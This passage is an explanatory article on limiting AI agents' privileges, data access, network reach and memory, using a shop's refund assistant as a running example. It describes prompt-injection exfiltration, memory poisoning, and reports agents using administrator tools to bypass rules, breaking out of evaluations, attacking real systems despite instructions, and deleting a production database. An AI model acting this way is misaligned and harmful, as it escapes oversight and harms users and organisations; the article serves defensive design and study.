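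*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because hand-written policies are error-prone and automatic updates rely on the model to ignore malicious instructions. The solver addresses the second problem if the approver rejects bad expansions. It cannot help if the first policy is too broad, because it compares each policy only with the previous one.

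### Models reach for more power than they need

A policy limits which tools an agent can use, but the model still chooses among them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested these choices in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three with broader powers, and any of the six could complete the task alone. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a busy server, and a second call succeeded. The researchers counted how often an agent used a broader tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

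Six of the 11 models used a broader tool than the task needed in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B but below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors were an important trigger. GPT-5.2 began with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but in 35 it switched to one after trying two ordinary tools. In another case, a small Qwen model hit a temporary error while enrolling a student in a biology course and immediately switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

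Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce the use of unnecessarily powerful tools. After one model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its use of such tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed specifically at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0 percent with little change on general tests. Yang and colleagues also tried an instruction to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions, which helped, but less so after tools had failed.

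Parkinson and colleagues ran the same scenarios with a label on each tool that gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show why one measure is not enough:

| Added information | Broader tool before trying all ordinary ones | Broader tool at any point | Completed with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
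| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the first rate but mostly delayed the use of broader tools. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used the administrator's version. Adding the instruction made the agent more likely to retry. Labels with irrelevant information, such as a response time, did not reduce the first rate for any of the eight models.

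Even with both measures, this model used a broader tool in 39.3 percent of scenarios. Removing the broader tools would reduce that to zero, though some tasks would then go unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used broader tools, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the failure and stopped. An operator could avoid much of this problem by having the surrounding program retry temporary errors, so the model doesn't have to handle them.

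### Who writes the policy

People give agents tasks in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate each task into permissions. Security staff can write careful rules for tasks they expect, but not for every request that a general assistant might receive. A model can write a policy for each request, but it makes the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured. The system can also ask the user, who knows what they meant but may not understand the permission. In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18 and 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. People who see that many prompts may stop reading them.

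Progent's approach assumes that the person who sets the task shares the operator's interests. This is reasonable for a personal assistant but not for the shop, whose tasks come from customers. A customer who writes "please refund all my orders from last year" would be helping to write the policy that is meant to restrain them. The shop is better off writing its own rules, which is feasible because most of its requests fall into a few types.

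Rules that are too strict can prevent an agent from finishing its task, and can also leave it with more permissions than a slightly looser rule would have given it at the start. Guidance that Microsoft published in July 2026 describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent read-only access, then wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants much broader access than the new work needs. Teams also grant administrator roles to get a trial running and never revoke them.

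Official guidance supports this principle. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, included "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications and traced it to excessive functions, permissions or autonomy. The general security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute, apply least privilege to both users and the programs that act for them. Microsoft gives more detailed advice for agents. It recommends a separate identity and a named owner for each agent, roles that match small tasks, a list of approved tools, and extra permissions that expire when the work is done. It also warns against relying on prompts in place of firm limits, and advises teams to review all of an agent's permissions as a set, because roles that are reasonable separately can be dangerous in combination.

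### Limits for the refund assistant

The shop can now restrict its assistant at all four levels. It removes 36 of the 40 tools and has the program reject calls to them. It requires an order lookup and a policy check before a refund. The program fills in the order number from the verified lookup and sends the money to the original means of payment, so the model chooses neither. The amount must satisfy

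$$\text{amount} \le \min(£50,\; \text{price paid} - \text{refunds already made})$$

A sub-agent that drafts replies receives the order details it needs and no tools.

With four tools in any order, the assistant had about a million possible sequences of 10 steps. If the program shows one tool at a time in a fixed order, the only possible sequences are the full four steps and the versions that stop early. A reviewer can check all of these in minutes. This makes the assistant less flexible, almost an ordinary form with a model that reads the email and writes the reply. A customer who wants to exchange a jumper for a larger size doesn't fit the sequence and has to wait for a member of staff.

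Without the second term in the formula, an agent could get round the cap by issuing ten £50 refunds on a £50 order, each within the limit. A rule that checks each call separately would allow this, so the payment service has to keep a running total across sessions. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such accumulation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. The payment service should also enforce the cap, because a limit set only in the agent's program does not apply to other programs that use the same payment key.

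The size of the cap is a business decision. If the shop has about 20 legitimate refunds a day and one in ten is larger than £50, staff must handle about two a day. Raising the cap to £200 might spare them most of that work, but with at most 20 refunds a day it would raise the maximum daily loss from £1,000 to £4,000. The shop can estimate the extra work from its past orders and calculate the maximum loss without predicting how the model will behave.

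Within these limits the assistant can still refund up to £50 on an order that the policy check has wrongly approved. The reply tool is harder to restrict because the message is free text. The program can fix the recipient, but a rule on the tool's arguments cannot reliably detect a false promise or another customer's address in the text.

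## Limiting data and network access

The refund assistant can put another customer's address in a reply only if it has read that address. Checking every reply is difficult, so it is better for the shop to limit what the assistant reads and which outside machines it can reach. Data minimization means giving a program only the data its task requires.

### One record per session

The assistant can open any of 1,000,000 customer records, although a typical request concerns only one. The shop could enforce a narrower limit like this:

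1. The customer signs in, and an ordinary program opens a ticket with that customer's number.
2. The program gets a credential from the database, a temporary key that can read only that customer's record.
3. The model calls the order lookup without naming a customer, and the program fills in the number from the ticket.
4. The database checks the credential at every read and refuses to return any other record.
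5. The credential expires when the session ends.

If the model supplied the number in step 3, a customer could claim a neighbour's account number and receive the neighbour's details. The program can't rely on the sender's email address either, because senders can forge it.

If the shop has $N$ customers and each of $s$ sessions can open at most $r$ records, then

$$\text{records disclosed} \le \min(N,\; s \times r)$$

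The worst disclosure in one session falls from 1,000,000 records to 1, whatever the model does. But the shop handles 5,000 sessions a day, so up to 5,000 records a day could still be exposed. If every session involved a different customer, it would take 200 days to expose all 1,000,000 records.

A customer who hides an instruction in their own email gets only their own record, which they could have looked up anyway. Exposing 5,000 records would require something that affects every session, such as a fault in step 3 or a malicious instruction in a returns policy that the assistant always reads. The shop should therefore guard its shared documents more closely than any single email.

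A general assistant has no ticket that determines what it should be able to access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers discuss and store code. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but not access the rest of GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the limits on the agent's access have to change while its context already contains text from strangers. Clearing the context first is safe, but makes the agent forget what it was doing.

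### Redaction, short-lived credentials and copies

Redaction removes details from a text before the model reads it. A program can replace a customer's name with a code such as NAME-1, let the model write "Dear NAME-1", and restore the name when it sends the reply. The model never needs the customer's card number, because the program sends refunds to the original payment method.

A redaction program can find card numbers easily because they have a fixed format, but it has much more trouble recognizing that a remark about a sister's funeral is private. If each of 5,000 daily sessions contains one sensitive detail and the program misses 1 percent of them, 50 details still reach the model each day. Leaving a field out of the lookup result is more reliable because the program doesn't have to recognize what is sensitive.

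A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it, but a program that reads 100 records a second can still copy 60,000 in ten minutes, so the credential also has to be narrow in scope. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential might let an agent into a system without establishing which actions its owner has authorized. If the surrounding program keeps the credential, as in MiniScope, the model can't repeat it in a reply.

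Giving the assistant a read-only copy of the database protects the original from deletion and alteration, but not from disclosure. A full copy adds to the hazardous inventory because the data can then leak from two places, so the shop should copy only the fields the assistant uses. A copy made overnight also won't show a refund issued the next morning, so the payment service still has to check the live total before paying.

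### A separate component that chooses the facts

Fixed fields work for the shop because its requests are so similar. A personal assistant might book a flight and then a dentist appointment, which require different facts about its user. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, a design that selects the facts for each task.

1. A persistent agent, which stores the user's long-term profile, receives the request and retrieves whatever might be relevant.
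2. A data minimizer passes on only the facts the task needs. If releasing a fact seems risky, it can withhold the fact and ask the user for a reason.
3. A new, short-lived agent does the task with those facts. It alone communicates with outside services.
4. A firewall checks every message between this agent and the outside against fixed formats and rules.
5. A filter checks the result before the persistent agent sees it, and the short-lived agent ends.

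In the paper's example, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris and a hostile hotel service asks for her social security number. The short-lived agent can't reveal the number because it never received it.

The experimenters tested the design with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. These are averages over its four domains:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
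|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Injection detector that stops the agent | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Model selects the tools before starting | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

(The paper's text gives 58.84 percent as the rate of successful attacks with no defence, but in its table this is the share of tasks completed under attack.)

AgentSandbox had the lowest average attack rate and reduced usefulness only slightly, though the completion rate for banking tasks under attack fell from 78.5 to 67.4 percent. The comparison used only one style of attack and tested all the components together. The firewall may account for much of the improvement, so the result is weak evidence for the data minimizer in particular.

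The minimizer can make mistakes, unlike a database that blocks access to every record but one, because its policy is a set of prompts that the system revises as it learns which disclosures were useful. The persistent agent also still holds the whole profile, and a planted instruction that got past the final filter would reach it.

### Access that nobody uses

Most organizations give employees broad access so that nobody has to wait for permission. An agent that runs under an employee's account inherits all of that access.

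Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million users and 3.6 billion permissions, about 1,500 per user. Over 90 days, workers used less than 4 percent of their access. More than a third of users had permissions that could cause irreversible damage. Oso sells software for controlling what agents may do, so it benefits from alarming figures, and the data come from its own customers. A 90-day window also misses tasks that people do once a year. Still, the result is consistent with the cloud study in which accounts used 1 percent of their permissions.

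The figure may understate how much data people can access unnecessarily, because Oso counts a permission as used if the person exercises it once, on any record. In Oso's hypothetical example, a support team can open 50,000 customer records and opens 4,000 of them in 90 days. The permission to read records counts as used for everyone who opened at least one, even though the team did not open 92 percent of the records.

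Oso also cites research by CyberArk, another security vendor, which found that 45 percent of enterprises applied the same privileged-access controls to agents as to people. Unused access is riskier with an agent than with an employee. An employee may not know that an export button exists, but an agent may find it while trying to get around an error, or because a planted instruction mentions it.

### Private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel

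Access to private data becomes much more dangerous in combination with two other things. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, described the combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. According to Willison (2025), an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
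- a way to communicate with the outside.

The attacker plants an instruction where the agent will read it, and the agent collects the data and sends it out. Willison lists 14 products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers found this kind of flaw between April 2023 and February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws quickly, usually by closing the outbound channel.

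He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%$$

and an attacker can send 14 emails in a few minutes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule, similar to the session limit that Parkinson and colleagues proposed for tools. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta also widened Willison's third property, sending data out, to include changing things.

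The logic behind the rule is simple. If $U$ stands for untrusted text, $P$ for private data and $O$ for an outbound channel, then

$$\text{data theft by prompt injection} \;\Rightarrow\; U \land P \land O$$

so removing any one of the three makes this kind of theft impossible. Other harms need fewer conditions, and the formula says nothing about them. Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox:

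| Removed | How the designer removes it | Why the theft fails | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | The planted instruction never arrives | The agent deletes the wrong messages by mistake |
| Private data | The agent works in a test environment | There is nothing worth stealing | A stranger's email makes it spend money, if it has a payment tool |
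| Outbound channel | The agent sends mail only to trusted recipients | The data cannot reach the attacker | It gives its user a false summary or bad advice |

Accidental deletion is a practical concern. Oso lists one case in which an agent deleted a production database at Replit, a coding platform, and another in which an agent accidentally deleted a user's storage in Google's Antigravity.

Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted text and the power to change things as safe, even though this pair can do harm without any private data. The objection seems right. Meta calls its rule a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule's guarantee is also weaker if the designer keeps all three properties and relies on human approval, because users may confirm a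 warning without reading it, as Meta concedes.

The refund assistant has to read and answer strangers' emails, so access to private data is the only one of the three properties the shop can reduce much. If each session can open one record and reply to one fixed recipient, the only private data it contains belong to the customer who will receive the reply. An instruction hidden in a product review might then make the assistant reveal that customer's address, but only to that customer. The instruction could still cause a wrong refund, and Meta's rule would still require supervision. At about 20 refunds a day, staff could approve each one.

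### Closing the outbound channel

Most of the 11 real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues examine involved information flowing where it should not have, and they attribute only a minority to a failure of least privilege. An agent may have good reason to read a document but none to send it anywhere, so the designer has to control both reading and sending.

Outbound channels are easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can carry stolen data, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click. If the agent writes the web address, it can include private text in it, and whoever runs the receiving server gets that text with the request. Meta therefore suggests that a travel assistant visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructs.

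Even a fixed list of addresses can leak a little. An agent that chooses one of $k$ approved pages conveys up to

$$\log_2 k$$

bits to anyone who can see which page it chose. With 1,024 pages that is 10 bits a visit, so six visits could convey a 16-digit card number, which takes about 53 bits. This would matter only if the attacker could see the visits. Sites that accept uploads are a more practical problem, since an agent that may connect to GitHub can publish private text there.

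The refund assistant needs to reach the order database, the payment service and the mail server. The shop can block every other connection with a network rule set outside the assistant's machine, so that a program the assistant writes cannot change it. If the shop keeps the tool that runs programs, this rule is probably its most valuable network limit. The machine also must not hold credentials for services the assistant doesn't need.

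Blocking connections to a site is too blunt for a browser agent, which may need to take some actions there but not others. Rules about the agent's clicks and keystrokes would make little sense, so Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that checks the web requests they produce. A request to delete a project looks the same whichever clicks led to it.

Some tasks need both the web and private data. Meta suggests letting an agent research on the open web first, then cutting its outbound connection before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because an agent that got its connection back could send out what it had read. The restriction also has to cover notes the agent keeps for a later session, since they could contain the same private data.

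### Tests that reached real systems

Several incidents in 2026 show what can happen when an agent's network access is wider than its task requires. In July, agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal (Help Net Security, 2026). In October, Anthropic said that Claude had submitted real forms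 and worked around site restrictions in tests and internal use (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

A correct configuration would have prevented the intrusion into the three organizations. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, had broken out of their evaluation, so preventing that attack would have required stronger containment.

The most detailed figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other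 two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Ten of 122 runs is about 8 percent, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents would do such things elsewhere. Some agents found and used material that others had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed.

AISI's exercise compared two simulated networks. The agents had internet access throughout, and AISI reported no comparison without it. The runs therefore can't show how much limiting internet access would have reduced the agents' success at the task, or whether it would have led them to try to break out. No agent tried to do so in these runs. Even without an experiment, it is clear that an agent with no route to the internet cannot contact a stranger through it.

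AISI had opened the internet partly so that agents could download tools and partly to reproduce the conditions a human attacker would have. A local store of approved tools would have met the first need. Reproducing an attacker's conditions safely is harder, although a realistic simulation comes close. When AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, again without the filters, the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs and touched no live system. The model and the test were different, so this result does not supply the missing comparison, but it shows an agent behaving badly while the network limit kept the consequences inside the simulation.

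Instructions were a poor substitute for a network limit. Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to exclude them. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up, Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall when AISI repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

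AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its internet controls before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic went further and cut off the live internet for all internal evaluations of its agents until it is confident that it can control and track them. Anthropic will move some evaluations offline and drop others, so a developer whose tests depend on the live web may lose some of them under this limit, while a refund assistant that never needed the web can do the same work without it.

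## Running without persistent memory

An agent with no route to the internet can still pick up hostile text from an earlier session if it keeps notes. A stranger's email might lead the refund assistant to write a note today that it reads next month while serving somebody else. Running an agent as a stateless system, which carries nothing from one session into the next, removes stored memory from the hazardous inventory.

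### The model, the session and the deployment

A language model is stateless by itself. Its weights stay fixed while people use it, so its output depends only on its input text and random sampling. A session is stateless if the surrounding program always starts from the same text and discards everything at the end. A deployment is stateless only if nothing that one session changes can affect a later one. This includes databases, mailboxes, files and tickets as well as the agent's notes.

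Few useful deployments meet that last definition. The shop's payment service, for example, has to keep its running total of refunds. The mailbox also carries information from one session to the next, since the assistant may reread an old message. The shop can make its sessions stateless, but it then has to list the state kept elsewhere.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) describes an experiment in which a planted document told agents to copy their outgoing email to an outside address. The agents saved this as a rule in one session and had an opportunity to follow it three sessions later. When Leong removed the tool for recalling saved facts, the attack failed completely on eight of nine open-weight models. In a separate test, three hosted models still sent the data in 32.5 to 97.5 percent of runs, because the planted document remained in the document store and the models found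 it there again.

Agents can also use ordinary files as memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that passed on their harmful goals through shared files after experimenters had disabled their memory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes text in one session and reads it much later during a scheduled task.

Software can keep state in places that people don't usually think of as memory. In 2023 a fault showed some ChatGPT users other people's names, billing addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers. According to tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), the functions that handled requests were stateless, but they shared a pool of connections to a cache, and one user's data stayed in a connection that another user's request then reused.

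### How memory enlarges the analysis

Leaving chance aside, a stateless session's output $y$ is a function of its input $x$. An agent with memory needs two functions. If $s_t$ is what the memory holds when session $t$ begins, then

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_t) \qquad\qquad s_{t+1} = W(s_t, x_t, y_t)$$

The first function produces the output and the second updates the memory. Because $s_t$ depends on $s_{t-1}$, which depends on $s_{t-2}$, and so on, every earlier session can affect the current one.

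An agent with $b$ bits of memory can have up to $2^b$ starting conditions. Three yes-or-no fields allow eight, and a reviewer can test them all. A note of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, allows $2^{800}$, or about $7 \times 10^{240}$. Most of these notes would be gibberish, and the agent would treat many of the others alike. But one plain sentence may change what the agent does, and nobody can list all such sentences in advance.

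Memory also makes the order of events matter. Suppose the shop sorts its emails into 10 types. A stateless assistant handles each type the same way regardless of earlier emails, so there are 10 cases to consider. If the assistant keeps notes, 100 emails can form $10^{100}$ different sequences of types, and each sequence could leave different notes.

### How far clean tests reach

Statelessness also makes test results go further. Let $p$ be the probability that a session fails. If sessions are independent, the probability that $n$ of them all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The evaluator finds the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

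$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A failure rate above $3/n$ would give a clean run less than a 5 percent chance, so the evaluator can put $p$ below $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. For 3,000 clean sessions, this gives the earlier limit of 0.1 percent per session.

If the assistant keeps notes, the evaluator might run the same 3,000 sessions as 30 histories of 100 sessions each, clearing the memory only between histories. Sessions within a history affect each other, so the test contains 30 independent trials. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/30, or 10 percent per history.

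Over 100 sessions the two results agree. A stateless assistant that fails in 0.1 percent of sessions has a chance of

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

of failing at least once in 100, and the exact formula for 30 clean histories also gives 9.5 percent. They differ after that. Over 500 sessions the stateless assistant has at most a 39 percent chance of any failure, and the 0.1 percent limit applies to session 5,000 as much as to session 5. For the assistant with notes, the test supplies no figure beyond session 100, because no history went further. If its notes always caused a failure at session 101, it would have passed every test.

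The number of histories in a test depends on who shares the memory. If every customer has separate notes and the evaluator simulates five emails from each, 3,000 sessions make 600 histories, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5 percent per customer. If all customers share one memory, 3,000 consecutive sessions are a single trial, and the exact formula gives a limit of 95 percent, which is too high to be useful. tianpan.co's *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which a company compares two versions of an agent on live traffic while both read and write the same notes. Clearing the memory before every test session would make the sessions independent, but the evaluator would then have tested the agent only with an empty memory.

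The limit still requires independent sessions and test inputs that resemble those in use. Engineers call a series of independent trials with a constant failure rate a Bernoulli process, and they disagree about whether software runs can be one. Ladkin (2022) argues in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that two critics' counterexamples to the idea violate the constraints any such model requires. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) recommends making test inputs realistic by basing them on an operational usage model, which describes how people use the software. The shop could approximate one by drawing its test emails at random from last year's mail.

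Such a sample is weak evidence of the failure rate in the week before Christmas, and no evidence of the rate for a new version of the model. It also leaves out attackers. Once an attacker finds a wording that works, a thousand people may copy it, and the failure rate can rise overnight even if the assistant has no memory.

In neither case can the shop feasibly show that its failure rate is very low. To show that fewer than one session in a billion fails, it would need 3 billion sessions without a failure, which is more than 1,600 years of mail at 5,000 a day. For this reason, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. A failure rate of 0.1 percent may be good enough where the worst outcome is a wrong refund.

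### False memories planted by attackers

Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store a false or hostile note through something it reads. An ordinary prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the context, but a poisoned note has to be stored only once, and the agent may then treat it as its own trusted knowledge.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways material gets into an agent's memory. The agent may obey an instruction to remember something, or follow a standing policy of saving whatever seems useful. The program may summarize a long session to save space. Some agents turn a completed task into a procedure for later use. In tests on two agent systems, attacks through these routes succeeded about half the time on average, and agents that wrote and read memory more readily were more vulnerable.

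The most detailed figures come from *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hid material in documents such as news articles and legal filings, then measured separately whether six models stored a false memory about the user, whether the system retrieved it in a later session, and whether the model acted on it. Some false memories were meant to change the assistant's opinions or recommendations ("behaviour" below), and others were meant to change what it did with its tools ("actions").

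| Measurement | Behaviour | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| False memory written by GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| False memory written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |
| Used once retrieved, related task (six models) | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All steps together, related task | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |
| All steps together, unrelated task | 0–1.0% | 0–5.0% |

The alarming figure of 60 to 89 percent applies only when the system has stored and retrieved the memory and the later task is related to it. The rates for all steps together are a better guide to the risk, and they are still high for most models. Because the rates are low on unrelated tasks, an evaluator who tests a poisoned agent on random tasks could easily miss the problem.

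Instructions to distrust outside documents helped some models much more than others. With the best-tuned instructions, Kimi-K2.6 stored 6.2 percent of the false behaviour memories, but the rate rose to 64.6 percent when the attack was adapted to those instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero against both versions of the attack.

A malicious note in an agent's memory can lie dormant for many sessions before it causes harm. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) planted such notes in a simulated email assistant and let it complete 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned something sensitive, such as their income. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack then succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the type of memory. An evaluator watching those 100 sessions would have seen nothing wrong. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) ran the benchmark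 on other models with ordinary memory. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 80 percent succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 with two of the four memory types. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, but a developer can change the model's behaviour in the next release.

Testers can also mistake inactivity for safety. Leong found three models that stored the forwarding rule but leaked nothing in 40 runs each. The task asked only for a draft, and these models almost never sent an email. When Leong asked them to send one, the three models leaked data in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that agents with low attack rates within a single interaction remained vulnerable when the attack was spread over several.

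### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can cause harm even when no user is malicious. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several people and reuse what they learned from one of them. In a hospital example, one user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that she means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. A later user asks the same question but means the calendar year, and gets the wrong number with no sign of the error.

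The experimenters wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and gave GPT-4o later tasks that it had completed correctly without them. The earlier conversation caused GPT-4o to fail the later task in 60 and 71 percent of trials on two hospital databases and in 57 percent in a simulated workplace chat. The experimenters paired each convention with tasks it was likely to affect, so failure rates would be lower in an ordinary office. But on one of the databases, 98 percent of the failures were confident wrong answers, which users would be unlikely to notice or report.

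Having a model clean each record before storing it reduced the rate in the workplace chat from 57 to 6 percent. It worked less well on the databases, where the rates fell from 71 to 33 percent and from 60 to 41 percent. The cleaning removed the sentence about the past 12 months but left the stored code that implemented it, and the agent copied that code.

The refund assistant could make the same kind of mistake. If an employee tells it during a postal strike to treat parcels as lost after 20 days instead of 10, it may keep doing so after the strike ends. Keeping separate notes for each customer would prevent it from applying one customer's preferences to another. The *Survey on Long-Term Memory Security* cites experiments in which dividing the memory store by user, or checking who owns an entry before using it, blocked the retrieval of other users' entries. Neither measure would remove an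 instruction that staff meant for all customers and forgot to withdraw.

### Memory with restrictions

Between full memory and none there are several compromises. Das and colleagues measured some of them on seven types of email task. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable store of past conversations:

| What the memory may hold or do | Average usefulness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
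| No restriction | 99% | 85% |
| Entries of at most 80 characters | 89% | 30% |
| Only the user's own messages | 89% | 5% |
| Nothing written after the agent reads outside text | 71% | 5% |
| Labelled entries, with no sending after outside text | 71% | 0% |
| No memory | 18% | 5% |

The 5 percent figure without memory is odd, since the attack had no notes to work through. Perhaps the assistant reread the hostile email, which was still in the inbox.

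**Expiry.** A note that the program deletes after 30 days can still have indirect effects later, because an agent that reads it may write a new note based on it, and the new note lasts another 30 days. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes how contaminated material survives this way through summaries. To limit the influence of old sessions, the program has to make sure that what a session writes does not depend on what it read from memory. A long time limit also achieves little. One of the memories that Das and colleagues tested dropped its oldest text when it was full, and the planted note was still there after 100 sessions.

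**Read-only memory.** If the agent can read its notes but only staff can write them, every session starts in the same state until staff change the notes. The evaluator can then treat sessions as independent, but has to test again after each change. The agent can't save what it learns. A mistake in the notes affects every customer, so staff should review them as carefully as they review the program.

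Typed memory replaces free text with fields that accept only a few values. For each customer, the shop might store one of four languages, whether a complaint is open, and the number of earlier refunds from 0 to 7. That takes 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits and allows 64 starting conditions. Running 3,000 clean sessions from each, or 192,000 in all, would give a 0.1 percent limit for every condition separately, however long the history that led to it. The assistant can still record the wrong value, but it cannot store an instruction in six bits. Shortening free text is a much weaker measure because eighty characters are enough for a short instruction to the agent. This is probably why it was the least effective restriction in the table.

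**Labelled memory.** Das and colleagues also proved that one design stops the two-session attack. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads outside text or a tainted note. From then until the session ends, the program labels every note the agent writes as tainted and blocks all sending. The agent can only write a planted note after reading the attacker's email, so the note is labelled as tainted, and any session that retrieves it can no longer send. The proof assumes that the program labels everything correctly. When Jiang and colleagues tested this design with GLM-5, attacks succeeded 10 percent of the time with two types of memory, so their version or scoring must have differed from what the proof assumes. The design would also be useless for the refund assistant, which has to read and reply to a stranger's email in every session.

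Jiang and colleagues' PerMIT design tries to avoid that drawback by letting selected items through. The model that plans and calls tools never sees untrusted memory directly. A second model, which has no tools, searches the memory and returns a reference to what it finds. If the first model needs the content, a gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model decides whether to release the value.

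Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this arrangement and checked them with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. According to the first theorem, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user approved, character for character, for that tool. The second compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that have the same user input, starting point and random choices but different untrusted memories. If $D$ is everything the gate displayed and decided, and $B$ is everything the planning model did, then

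$$D(\rho_1) = D(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\rho_1) = B(\rho_2)$$

Hidden memory can therefore affect the agent only through what appears at the gate. The analysis then has to cover only a series of visible decisions instead of every possible memory, but those decisions can still be wrong. An approval also covers a value and a tool but not a purpose, so once the user has approved an address for sending mail, the agent can use it again for a different message.

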